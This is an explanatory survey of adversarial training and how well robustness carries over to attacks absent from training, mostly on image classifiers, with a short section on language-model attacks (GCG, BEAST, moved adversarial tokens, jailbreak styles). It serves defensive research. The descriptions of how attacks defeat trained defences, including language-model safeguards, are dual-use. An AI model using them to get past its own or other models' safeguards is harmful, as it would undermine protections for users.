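# How far adversarially trained robustness carries over to attacks not seen in training

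## Adversarial training and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by teaching it to respond correctly to inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers in 2013, and it has since spread to language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an industry-standard approach. It works fairly well against the attack used in training, but an attacker can choose a different one, and developers seldom know in advance which it will be. How much of the protection carries over, and whether bigger models keep more of it, depends a good deal on how the new attack differs from the one used in training.

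### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described them in image classifiers. For each picture that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it to another class. They always found such a change, and it was usually too small to see.

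Small adversarial changes to a picture can reduce a network's accuracy more than heavy random noise does. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. The adversarial digits looked almost unchanged, but the networks under attack got none of them right.

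In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with its labels). To explain this, they consider one unit of a network that adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, where the weights have average size m. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. This shift can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε, because an image has thousands of pixels and their effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. Theorists are still studying this weakness more than a decade later, for example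 in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What the attacker may do

A defender has to begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. The altered versions of an input that the threat model allows make up the input's perturbation set. For images, the usual rule is a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same and assumes an attacker who knows the model completely.

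The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it, and three norms come up again and again:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: square all the individual changes, add them, take the root. The attacker can spend an l2 budget on large changes to a few pixels or on small changes to many.
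- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so one large change costs as much as many small ones with the same total.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work starts from:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the change the attacker makes. S is the set of changes the threat model allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data.

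The inner maximum in the formula is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. The attack is then run again, because the earlier adversarial examples were computed against the old weights.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner search. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, computes which direction raises the loss for each pixel, takes a small step in that direction, cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of size 2 with an l-infinity budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

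Adversarial training works mainly because of the inner search for worst-case perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training with a crude one-step attack on MNIST, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise with the same l-infinity limit, and the error rate on attacked digits was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The noisy digits came from the same perturbation set as the attacked ones, but training on them gave almost no protection against the worst cases in that set.

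If the loss is small even for the worst change in S, then no change in S can fool the model. This guarantee is strong, but it applies only to changes in S. The objective doesn't include changes outside S, so training doesn't directly optimize the model's response to them. The model often does well on them to some extent, but nothing in the objective requires it.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, show formally when low risk in training carries over. If every perturbation available to the test attacker was also available to the training attacker, the worst loss under the test attack cannot exceed the worst loss under the training attack. If the test attacker can make other perturbations, the risk may be higher by an unknown amount. Dai and colleagues derive a limit on the extra risk, but it depends on how far the test attack moves the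 model's internal features, which the defender cannot measure without knowing the attack. They avoid this problem only by assuming some relation between how far the training attack moves the features and how far the new attack does.

Even inside S, the guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst change and the final loss is close to zero. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence for the first condition. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points, and the losses it reached were all very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The second condition was not met on CIFAR-10, where their 2017 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The best later model that Croce and colleagues list reaches about 66.6% against a stronger test with the same limit on perturbation size.

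### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Strictly, it should count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, but computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. For this reason, many papers on image classifiers use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, each run on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

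Work on language models more often reports the attack success rate, where lower is better for the defender. Howe and colleagues take the examples that a classifier gets right before the attack and report the share it gets wrong afterwards. For chat models, they use harmful requests that the model at first refused, and another language model judges whether the attack got the chat model to answer.

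Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not generally add up to 100%, because inputs the model got wrong without an attack also lower robust accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 86.8% on ordinary images to 49.0% under attack, the attack success rate is 37.8/86.8, or about 44%.

Union accuracy is stricter than either. It is the share of inputs on which the model withstands every attack in a stated set.

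### Five ways an attack can be new

Researchers do not agree on what "unseen" means. Dai and colleagues reserve "unforeseen" for an attacker who can do everything the training attacker could and more. They note that others use the word for any attack left out of training, whether or not it is stronger. The broader usage is more convenient for comparing experiments, as long as one specifies how the attack is new. An attack can be new in five main ways, which range roughly from mild to severe.

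The mildest kind of unseen attack is a stronger version of the training attack, run for more steps or with a larger perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of PGD. In testing, its robust accuracy was 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. Extra steps stay within the set of changes allowed in training, while a larger budget goes beyond it, so the two are best treated separately even though both count as "stronger".

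An attacker may also search the same set by a different method. Howe and colleagues trained language classifiers against GCG, which uses gradients to choose the tokens (words or pieces of words) it adds to a prompt. They then tested the classifiers against BEAST, which builds its added text token by token and keeps the most damaging candidates as it goes.

The position of an attack matters mainly for text. If a model has learned to resist adversarial tokens at the end of a prompt, an attacker can put them in the middle or at the start instead. Training never covered these prompts, even if the tokens come from the same vocabulary and the same search method.

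An attack that uses another norm or another kind of distortion departs further from the training attack. A model trained on perturbations bounded in l-infinity norm may face perturbations bounded in l2 norm, or an attack with no norm limit on pixel changes, such as one that warps the image or shifts its colours.

Attacks on chat models can also differ in their style of persuasion. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to give help it was trained to refuse. It may be a string of gibberish, a role-play, or a harmful request split into innocent-looking pieces. No one has a norm that measures the distance between these, and even the perturbation set is hard to write down.

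The order is only rough. A new search method can defeat a network if the training attack was weak, even though it searches perturbations that training supposedly covered. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks adapted to the narrow range of examples that this attack produces, and PGD with the same budget broke them completely.

### A worked example: three attacks on CIFAR-10

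Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 image classifier (about 23.5 million parameters) on CIFAR-10, each against a different attack, and tested every copy against all the attacks. Two of the attacks limit the size of the change to the image, one by its l-infinity norm and the other by its l2 norm. Another, StAdv, warps the image slightly without changing its colours. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

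| Training attack | No attack | l-infinity (8/255) | l2 (1) | StAdv (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

The numbers in the column heads are the test budgets. The l-infinity and l2 budgets also appear in the evaluation command of the public code, *perceptual-advex*, and the StAdv budget comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). Nie and colleagues reprint the three trained rows as a baseline for their own defence, which cleans images before classifying them, so their matching results do not independently confirm the originals. Laidlaw and colleagues presumably trained at the same budgets, though they do not state this explicitly for l-infinity and l2.

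The row for the model trained on l-infinity shows robust accuracy dropping from 49.0% to 19.2% when the attack switches to l2. But part of any such drop could arise because the new attack is harder. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained directly on the new attack. The transfer share is the gain in robust accuracy on the new attack from training on a different one, divided by the gain from training on the new attack itself. Both gains are relative to the undefended model, which here scores zero against all three attacks, so each share is just the ratio of the two robust accuracies.

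Training on l-infinity gives about 40% (19.2 / 47.8) of the available protection against l2, while training on l2 gives about 81% (39.5 / 49.0) of the available protection against l-infinity. Carryover between two attacks therefore depends on which one was used in training.

On CIFAR-10, the two directly trained models score almost the same on their own attacks (49.0% and 47.8%). This does not fit well with the idea that l2 is just the harder attack and that training on hard attacks also protects against easier ones.

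The shape of the two perturbation sets may be a better clue. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An l2 budget of 1, spread evenly, allows a change of about 4.6/255 to each of them, so the l2-trained model has met changes that look like l-infinity attacks at a bit over half strength. The l-infinity-trained model has never met a change of more than 8/255 to any value, whereas an l2 attacker can put the whole budget into a few pixels. Neither set contains the other, and so neither direction comes with a guarantee. (For some simple kinds of data there is even a proof that robustness to one norm works against robustness to another.)

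The same pattern appears more strongly on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, the share is about 9% from l-infinity to l2 and about 83% from l2 to l-infinity. The budgets differ from those on CIFAR-10, so results on the two datasets are not strictly comparable, but the asymmetry is in the same direction.

Much less robustness carries over to or from StAdv, an attack that bends the picture. On CIFAR-10 the share is 9% from l-infinity to StAdv, 14% from l2 to StAdv, and less than 1% from StAdv to either norm. A small shift of a sharp edge changes some pixel values greatly while the picture looks the same, so norms on pixel values are a poor guide to what StAdv can do. Union accuracy, the percentage of images on which a model withstands every attack, is even lower. Against these three attacks plus a recolouring attack, it is 1.0% for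 the l-infinity-trained model and 4.0% for the l2-trained model.

Transfer shares need careful interpretation because they are measured against direct training, whose accuracy isn't necessarily the highest achievable. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the StAdv budget in training but kept the test unchanged, accuracy against StAdv rose from 53.9% to 76.1%. Measured against that model, the share from l2 to StAdv falls from 14% to about 10%. I would use the ratio to distinguish 80% from 40%, but not to make much finer distinctions.

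### Two questions about model size

All the networks in the table are the same size, so the table cannot show the effect of size. Asking whether robustness "generalises better" in larger models usually means asking one of two things: whether the larger model is more robust to the new attack, or whether it keeps a larger share of what it learned. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a small model and a large model both start with no robustness. After training on a different attack, the small model scores 20% against the new attack and the large model scores 30%. After training on the new attack itself, they score 40% and 60%. The large model is more robust in both cases and is clearly the safer one to deploy, but both models have a transfer share of one half, so the large model's robustness does not transfer any better.

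Howe and colleagues found that robustness carried over differently depending on how the new attack differed from the one used in training. When classifiers trained against GCG were tested on BEAST, their robustness to BEAST rose in proportion to their robustness to GCG, and model size neither helped nor hurt this transfer. When the adversarial tokens were moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. Models of all sizes failed to withstand the attack when the tokens were placed at the very start.

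Earlier findings that greater network capacity helps mostly concern the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, while progressively larger ones fitted the attacked images better. But their networks were tiny by present standards, and learning a defence against the training attack does not show that it will extend to a new one.

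Models of different sizes also usually differ in other ways. Croce and colleagues mark which models in their ranking had extra training data, because extra data alone gives a clear advantage in both ordinary and robust accuracy. Comparing sizes also requires equal amounts of adversarial training, which can be measured in rounds or in computation. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation.

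## Image classifiers trained against several perturbation norms

### The geometry of the three norms

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for classifiers on the large photo collection ImageNet, consists of 150,528 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 4/255, the change has an l-infinity size of 4/255, an l2 length of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, and an l1 length of 4/255 × 150,528, or about 2,361. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tests ImageNet models with budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. The change equals the l-infinity budget but is about three times the l2 budget and nine times the l1 budget.

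An l2 attacker with a budget of 2 can move four values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Each of those four changes is 64 times the l-infinity limit. An l1 attacker with a budget of 255 can do the same to 255 values. None of the three perturbation sets contains another, so training on one does not cover parts of the others.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, compares the accuracy of ten RobustBench models under l-infinity attacks with their accuracy under the worst of several norms. The average drop was 23.5 percentage points, and models trained against l-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against l1 attacks.

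A successful l1 attack doesn't always need a few large changes, though. *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) puts a cap on the change to any single value and checks how many attacks still work. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, capped attacks that changed no value by more than about 4/255 could succeed by touching many more values. But for transformers trained on l-infinity, the strong attack APGD kept 95% of its successes only without any cap. That fits the geometry: training had dealt with the small changes, and the large ones were still open. (An older attack, SLIDE, gave a different result on ImageNet, where a cap of 4/255 was enough, so the pattern depends partly on the attack.)

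### A model in which two kinds of robustness conflict

Training on several norms at once seems the obvious remedy, but it could fail if resisting one norm requires giving up resistance to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this happens in a simple statistical model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features:

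- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half), and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

Each of the features x₁ to x_d is nearly useless alone. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so the noise in each feature is fifty times the signal. The sum of the features is much more useful, because its signal grows with d and its noise only with √d. The sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

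A classifier that uses only x₀ resists every l-infinity change smaller than 1, but an l1 attacker can defeat it by changing that one feature by 1. A classifier that sums the weak features is more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks, because shifting each feature by 0.04 reverses the sum, whereas an l1 attacker needs a total change of about 200 just to bring it to zero.

The theorem shows that if the l-infinity budget is 2η and the l1 budget is 2, every classifier, including any combination of the two, has an average error rate of at least 1/2 over the two attacks. A classifier that always answers +1 also has an error rate of 1/2.

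The proof needs only one attack for each norm. The l-infinity attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature, which moves their means from yη to −yη. The l1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change of exactly 2 in l1 norm. After the l-infinity attack, an example with label +1 has an x₀ that still points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example with label −1 has exactly the same distribution after the l1 attack. The correct labels are opposite, so a classifier's accuracies against these two attacks add up to 100%.

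The conflict depends on two assumptions. All the information about the label is in two separate groups of features, and each attacker has a large enough budget to reverse one group completely. Tramèr and Boneh give an example in which the second assumption fails and a nonlinear classifier reaches at least 65% union accuracy. The l-infinity budget is 1.5η and the l1 budget is 3, with α = 2, p₀ of about 0.977 and d of at least 200. The classifier adds up the weak features but uses only the sign of x₀, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing x₀ further once its sign has changed.

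This does not prove that the conflict must hold for natural images. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data. There is also reason to doubt it because people can still name the object in a photograph after an attack with the usual budgets, which would be impossible if attacked images of cats had the same distribution as attacked images of dogs. The theorem is better read as showing how a conflict could arise in networks that rely on features of these two kinds, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

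### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and gradient masking

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on several perturbation types. Both run an attack of each type on every training image. The "average" strategy then trains on all the resulting images, while the "worst-case" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss, which directly targets union accuracy. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as much compute as ordinary adversarial training.

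The MNIST experiments used the small convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. Training on l-infinity alone gave 91.1% accuracy against l-infinity attacks but only 12.1% against l1 and 11.3% against l2, close to the 12.4% and 8.5% of an undefended network. Robustness from training on l2 carried over well to l1, with a transfer share of about 84%, but not to l-infinity, where accuracy was 0.4%.

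Networks trained on all three norms together reached a union accuracy of 49.9% with the average strategy and 52.4% with the worst-case strategy. Networks trained on a single norm scored at least 71.8% on that norm, so one network could have reached 71.8% on all three if training for the three norms had not conflicted.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though damaging changes exist. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. The l-infinity-trained network learns first-layer filters that do not respond to pixel values below 0.3, so an l-infinity attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot activate them from a black background. An l2 or l1 attacker can activate them by pushing a pixel past 0.3, but the gradient is zero up to that threshold, so PGD cannot identify which pixels to push.

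Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. The l-infinity-trained network scored 78.1% against l2 PGD but only 14.0% against an l2 attack that uses no gradients. A network trained on l2 directly scored 74.7% against l2 PGD and 71.8% against all the l2 attacks together. Testing only with PGD would have made l-infinity training look more protective against l2 attacks than l2 training.

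The networks trained on three norms learned the same thresholds. They were trained on gradient-based attacks in all three norms, and masking the gradients is one way to reduce the loss on such attacks. Good carryover on MNIST is therefore suspect unless the test includes a gradient-free attack.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. With a wide ResNet and budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1, the networks trained on a single norm scored 71.0% and 66.2% respectively against the attacks they were trained on. Worst-case training reached 61.1% against the union of the two attacks, about 5 points below the ceiling of 66.2%. Both multi-norm networks classified every attacked training image correctly, so the shortfall on test images comes from poor generalisation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they cannot learn features that resist both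 attacks.

### Attacks that mix perturbation types

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one perturbation type for each image. An attacker could also mix two types on the same image, for example by using 40% of the l-infinity budget and 60% of the l1 budget. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. It combines a perturbation of the first type, scaled by β, with one of the second type, scaled by 1 − β, for any β from 0 to 1.

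An attacker gains nothing by mixing two norms against a linear classifier. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a mixed change shifts it by the weighted average of the two separate shifts, which cannot exceed the larger one. This limit does not hold for nonlinear classifiers. In the statistical model with the smaller l-infinity budget, where 65% union accuracy is possible, an affine attacker can set x₀ and the means of all the weak features to zero. This removes all information about the label, so every classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

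On real images, the drop in accuracy depended on which perturbations were mixed. The CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity and l1 perturbations fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that it behaves almost linearly close to the data. Mixing l-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts caused larger drops in networks trained on both types, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Training had covered both components of each mixed attack at full strength, so only the combination was new.

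### Multi steepest descent and its later retesting

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that running separate attacks wastes information, because each attack searches its own set and ignores the others. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single attack instead. At every step it:

1. computes the gradient of the loss once;
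2. forms one candidate step per norm: an equal step on every pixel for l-infinity, a step along the gradient for l2, and a step on the few most influential pixels for l1;
3. cuts each candidate back to the budget of its own norm;
4. keeps the candidate with the highest loss and continues from there.

The search can therefore take an l1 step after an l-infinity step, which separate attacks never do. On MNIST, with the same architecture and budgets as before, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-18 with budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. MSD reached 47.0% union accuracy there, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training.

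Some of that advantage came from tuning. Maini and colleagues obtained 42.1% on MNIST with worst-case training, where Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4%. They also found worst-case training hard to tune. Only 10% of the settings they tried gave more than 40% on MNIST, while about 40% of the MSD runs gave more than 50%. Being easier to tune is a benefit, but it doesn't mean a method's best achievable accuracy is higher.

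Stronger attacks later showed that the reported l1 accuracies were too high. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) found that earlier l1 attacks first reduced the perturbation to fit the l1 limit and then clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1. Clipping reduced the perturbation again, so it was often smaller than the limit allowed. The paper's attack, l1-APGD, enforces both constraints in one exact step. It also changes many pixels at first and fewer later, and starts with three times the allowed l1 limit before reducing it. With l1-APGD in the test ensemble, l1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 53.0% to 46.5% for MSD and from 54.0% to 46.8% for average training. Since union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on any one norm, the 47.0% union accuracy reported for MSD was also slightly too high.

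Reported accuracy against attacks not seen in training fell much further in Croce and Hein's tests. Xu and Yang had reported 59.6% l1 accuracy for a model trained on l-infinity perturbations, but Croce and Hein measured 7.6%. For a method by Kim and colleagues, the reported figure was 81.2%, but a model that Croce and Hein retrained with the original code scored 15.1%.

Weak attacks also distort the transfer share when they are used in training, because they lower the score of the directly trained network that serves as the benchmark. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on l1 alone scored 7.9% against l1, and one trained on l-infinity scored 16.0%. The transfer share is over 200% because the l1 training failed. The network had probably overfitted to its training attack, as Mądry and colleagues' networks did with one-step attacks. Training with l1-APGD later gave a score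 of about 60% against l1.

In their fine-tuning paper, Croce and Hein used each method to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under one protocol, then tested the resulting models with the stronger attacks. Worst-case training and MSD reached nearly the same union accuracy, at 44.0% and 43.9%.

### Training on the extremes and covering the middle

Croce and Hein also asked whether training needs to include all three norms. Their argument extends the one about affine attacks. If a linear classifier withstands every allowed l1 change and every allowed l-infinity change, it also withstands every mixture of them. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity, these two sets of changes alone include every l2 change up to a length of about 0.22. Adding the mixtures raises this length to about 0.62, above the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

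Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) never uses an l2 attack. For each batch of images, it runs either an l1 or an l-infinity attack, and during fine-tuning it more often picks the norm on which the network currently makes more errors. The resulting ResNet-18 scored 66.4% against l2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on them directly.

In a later experiment, *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the l2 budget to 1.5, well beyond 0.62, and kept the other two budgets. E-AT then scored 25.5% against l2, while worst-case training that included l2 attacks scored 35.7%. So robustness carried over almost fully to an unseen norm when the new perturbations lay between the training ones, but much less when they lay outside. The linear argument predicted this boundary fairly well, even though the networks are not linear.

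### RAMP

Jiang and Singh report that when a network trained on l-infinity attacks is trained further on l1 attacks, it loses much of its l-infinity robustness within a single pass through the data. Their method, RAMP, has two parts meant to limit such losses.

RAMP's logit pairing acts on the network's logits, which are its raw class scores. For every image, RAMP builds one l-infinity and one l1 adversarial version. It selects the images whose l-infinity version the network still classifies correctly, and penalizes differences between the predicted class probabilities for their two versions. It adds this penalty to the ordinary worst-case loss on the two versions. The selected images already withstand the l-infinity attack, so making them robust to the l1 attack as well can raise union accuracy.

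The other part combines updates from ordinary and adversarial training. In each round, RAMP trains one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on attacked ones, both from the same starting weights. It then compares the two weight changes layer by layer. Where they point in broadly the same direction, RAMP multiplies the ordinary change by the cosine of the angle between them. Where they conflict, it drops the ordinary change. The final update is the average of this filtered change and the adversarial one.

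The next table gives the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. The RAMP row comes from Jiang and Singh, and the other rows come from Croce and Hein.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity (8/255) | l2 (0.5) | l1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| l2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
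| Average of three | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Worst of three | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

RAMP's lead over the 2019 worst-case method is 0.6 points, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. RAMP had a clearer lead over E-AT in fine-tuning a small XCiT transformer on ImageNet with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, reaching 29.1% union accuracy compared with 23.4% for E-AT.

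If an undefended network scores about zero, the single-norm rows show roughly 87% of protection carrying over from l-infinity to l2, and 57% from l2 to l-infinity. The worked example of Laidlaw and colleagues showed the opposite asymmetry, with the same l-infinity budget but an l2 budget twice as large. The networks and test attacks also differ, but the smaller l2 budget here is the most likely cause, so the share that carries over depends on the budgets as well as the norms.

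*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP's framework with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far on a ResNet-18 at two other sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mix of expert networks and reaches 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for MSD.

### Carryover beyond the norms

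Training on several norms also helps against some attacks that no norm describes well. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks absent from training, including adversarial patches, fog, snow and elastic warping. Average accuracy over the eight was 30.5% after l-infinity training and 40.4% after multi-norm training with E-AT. When the attacker could choose any of the eight for each image, accuracy was 2.0% and 15.9% respectively, a large relative gain that still leaves about five images in six misclassified.

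All these accuracies are upper bounds, and the history of l1 testing shows how far they can fall. Certified training avoids the problem by proving that no allowed change alters the answer. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) extends it to several norms in a framework called CURE. The basic technique replaces an image with a box of possible pixel values and carries lower and upper bounds through every layer. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

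CURE trains on l2 and l-infinity boxes together, and its strongest versions also align the two sets of bounds, much as RAMP aligns logits. With a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 and budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 1 for l-infinity, l2 and l1, certified union accuracy rose from 3.5% with l-infinity training to 29.3% with CURE fine-tuning, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 51.8% to 40.2%. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3, 1 and 2, union accuracy rose from 38.5% to 70.5%. On TinyImageNet, with much smaller budgets of 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255, it rose from 12.9% to 23.5%.

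The certified guarantees extend a little to changes not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy against rotations and other geometric changes was 28.1% after l-infinity training and 34.9% with the best version of CURE. The l1 budget in these tests is a twelfth of the one in the table above, so the certified and attack-based figures are not comparable.

### Network size, data and architecture

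None of these experiments varies network size widely while keeping everything else fixed. The closest comparison is between two wide ResNets that Gowal and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks with extra data, one with about 37 million parameters (WRN-28-10) and one with about 267 million (WRN-70-16). Croce and Hein tested both on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before any multi-norm training. The larger network had higher robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks (65.6% versus 62.9%), about the same against l2 (66.9% versus 67.2%), and lower against l1 (8.1% versus 10.8%). With so few images the l1 difference may be chance, but there is no sign that seven times the parameters improved carryover to l2 or l1.

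Network size again mattered little after multi-norm fine-tuning. RAMP brought the smaller network to 52.9% union accuracy and the larger one to 53.3%. In Jiang and Singh's results for this pair, RAMP's lead over E-AT shrank from 2.4 points on the smaller network to 1.7 on the larger, although they write that RAMP helps more as models grow.

Extra training data helped more than a larger model. After E-AT fine-tuning, a WRN-28-10 trained with extra data reached 50.1%, while a wide ResNet about five times its size, trained without extra data, reached 46.2%.

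Architecture may matter even more. Croce and Hein also tested two ImageNet models that Bai and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks, a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT vision transformer, each with somewhat over 20 million parameters. They scored almost the same against l-infinity attacks, at 36.7% and 35.6%. Against l2 attacks with a budget of 2, the ResNet scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%. Their training may also have differed in some details, but this gap of 24 points is far larger than any between the two wide ResNets.

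## The ImageNet-UA tests with unforeseen distortions

Snowfall or a warped lens can change a photograph by far more than the usual norm budgets allow and still leave it easy to recognise. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark to test whether adversarial training on norm-bounded attacks helps against such distortions. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark in a new version of the paper with the same title. Both versions use "unforeseen" in the broad sense of an attack left out of training, and both assume the attacker knows the model completely.

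### Turning a distortion into an attack

A program that draws snow on a photograph usually sets its hidden parameters, such as the position and brightness of each flake, at random. If the program is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a parameter changes the picture smoothly, an attacker can use gradients to choose the parameters instead. Kaufmann and colleagues write the attacked image as A(x, δ), where x is the original image, A is the drawing program and δ is the hidden parameters. The budget ε limits the size of δ, not the change to the pixels.

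The search is PGD applied to δ. For snow it works as follows:

1. The attack scatters a few non-zero values over an empty grid and passes a filter over the grid, which turns each value into a flake.
2. It lays the flakes over the photograph and runs the classifier.
3. It computes how the classifier's loss would change if each flake were slightly brighter or dimmer.
4. It adjusts all the flakes in the harmful direction, scales them back if they exceed the budget, and repeats, 100 times in the ImageNet tests.

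Other distortions use the same search with a different drawing program. The Gabor attack covers the picture with striped noise and optimises the sparse grid of values that generates the noise. The JPEG attack converts small blocks of the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, changes those slightly and converts them back. The Elastic attack moves each pixel by a small, optimised distance. It is a version of StAdv, the warping attack in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, with the movements smoothed so that neighbouring pixels shift together.

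Random snow barely affects a modern classifier. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 75.2% without snow, 74.8% with random snow and 3.1% with optimised snow. Kang and colleagues noticed that the flakes became fainter during optimisation, so light snow in the right places lowers accuracy more than heavier random snow.

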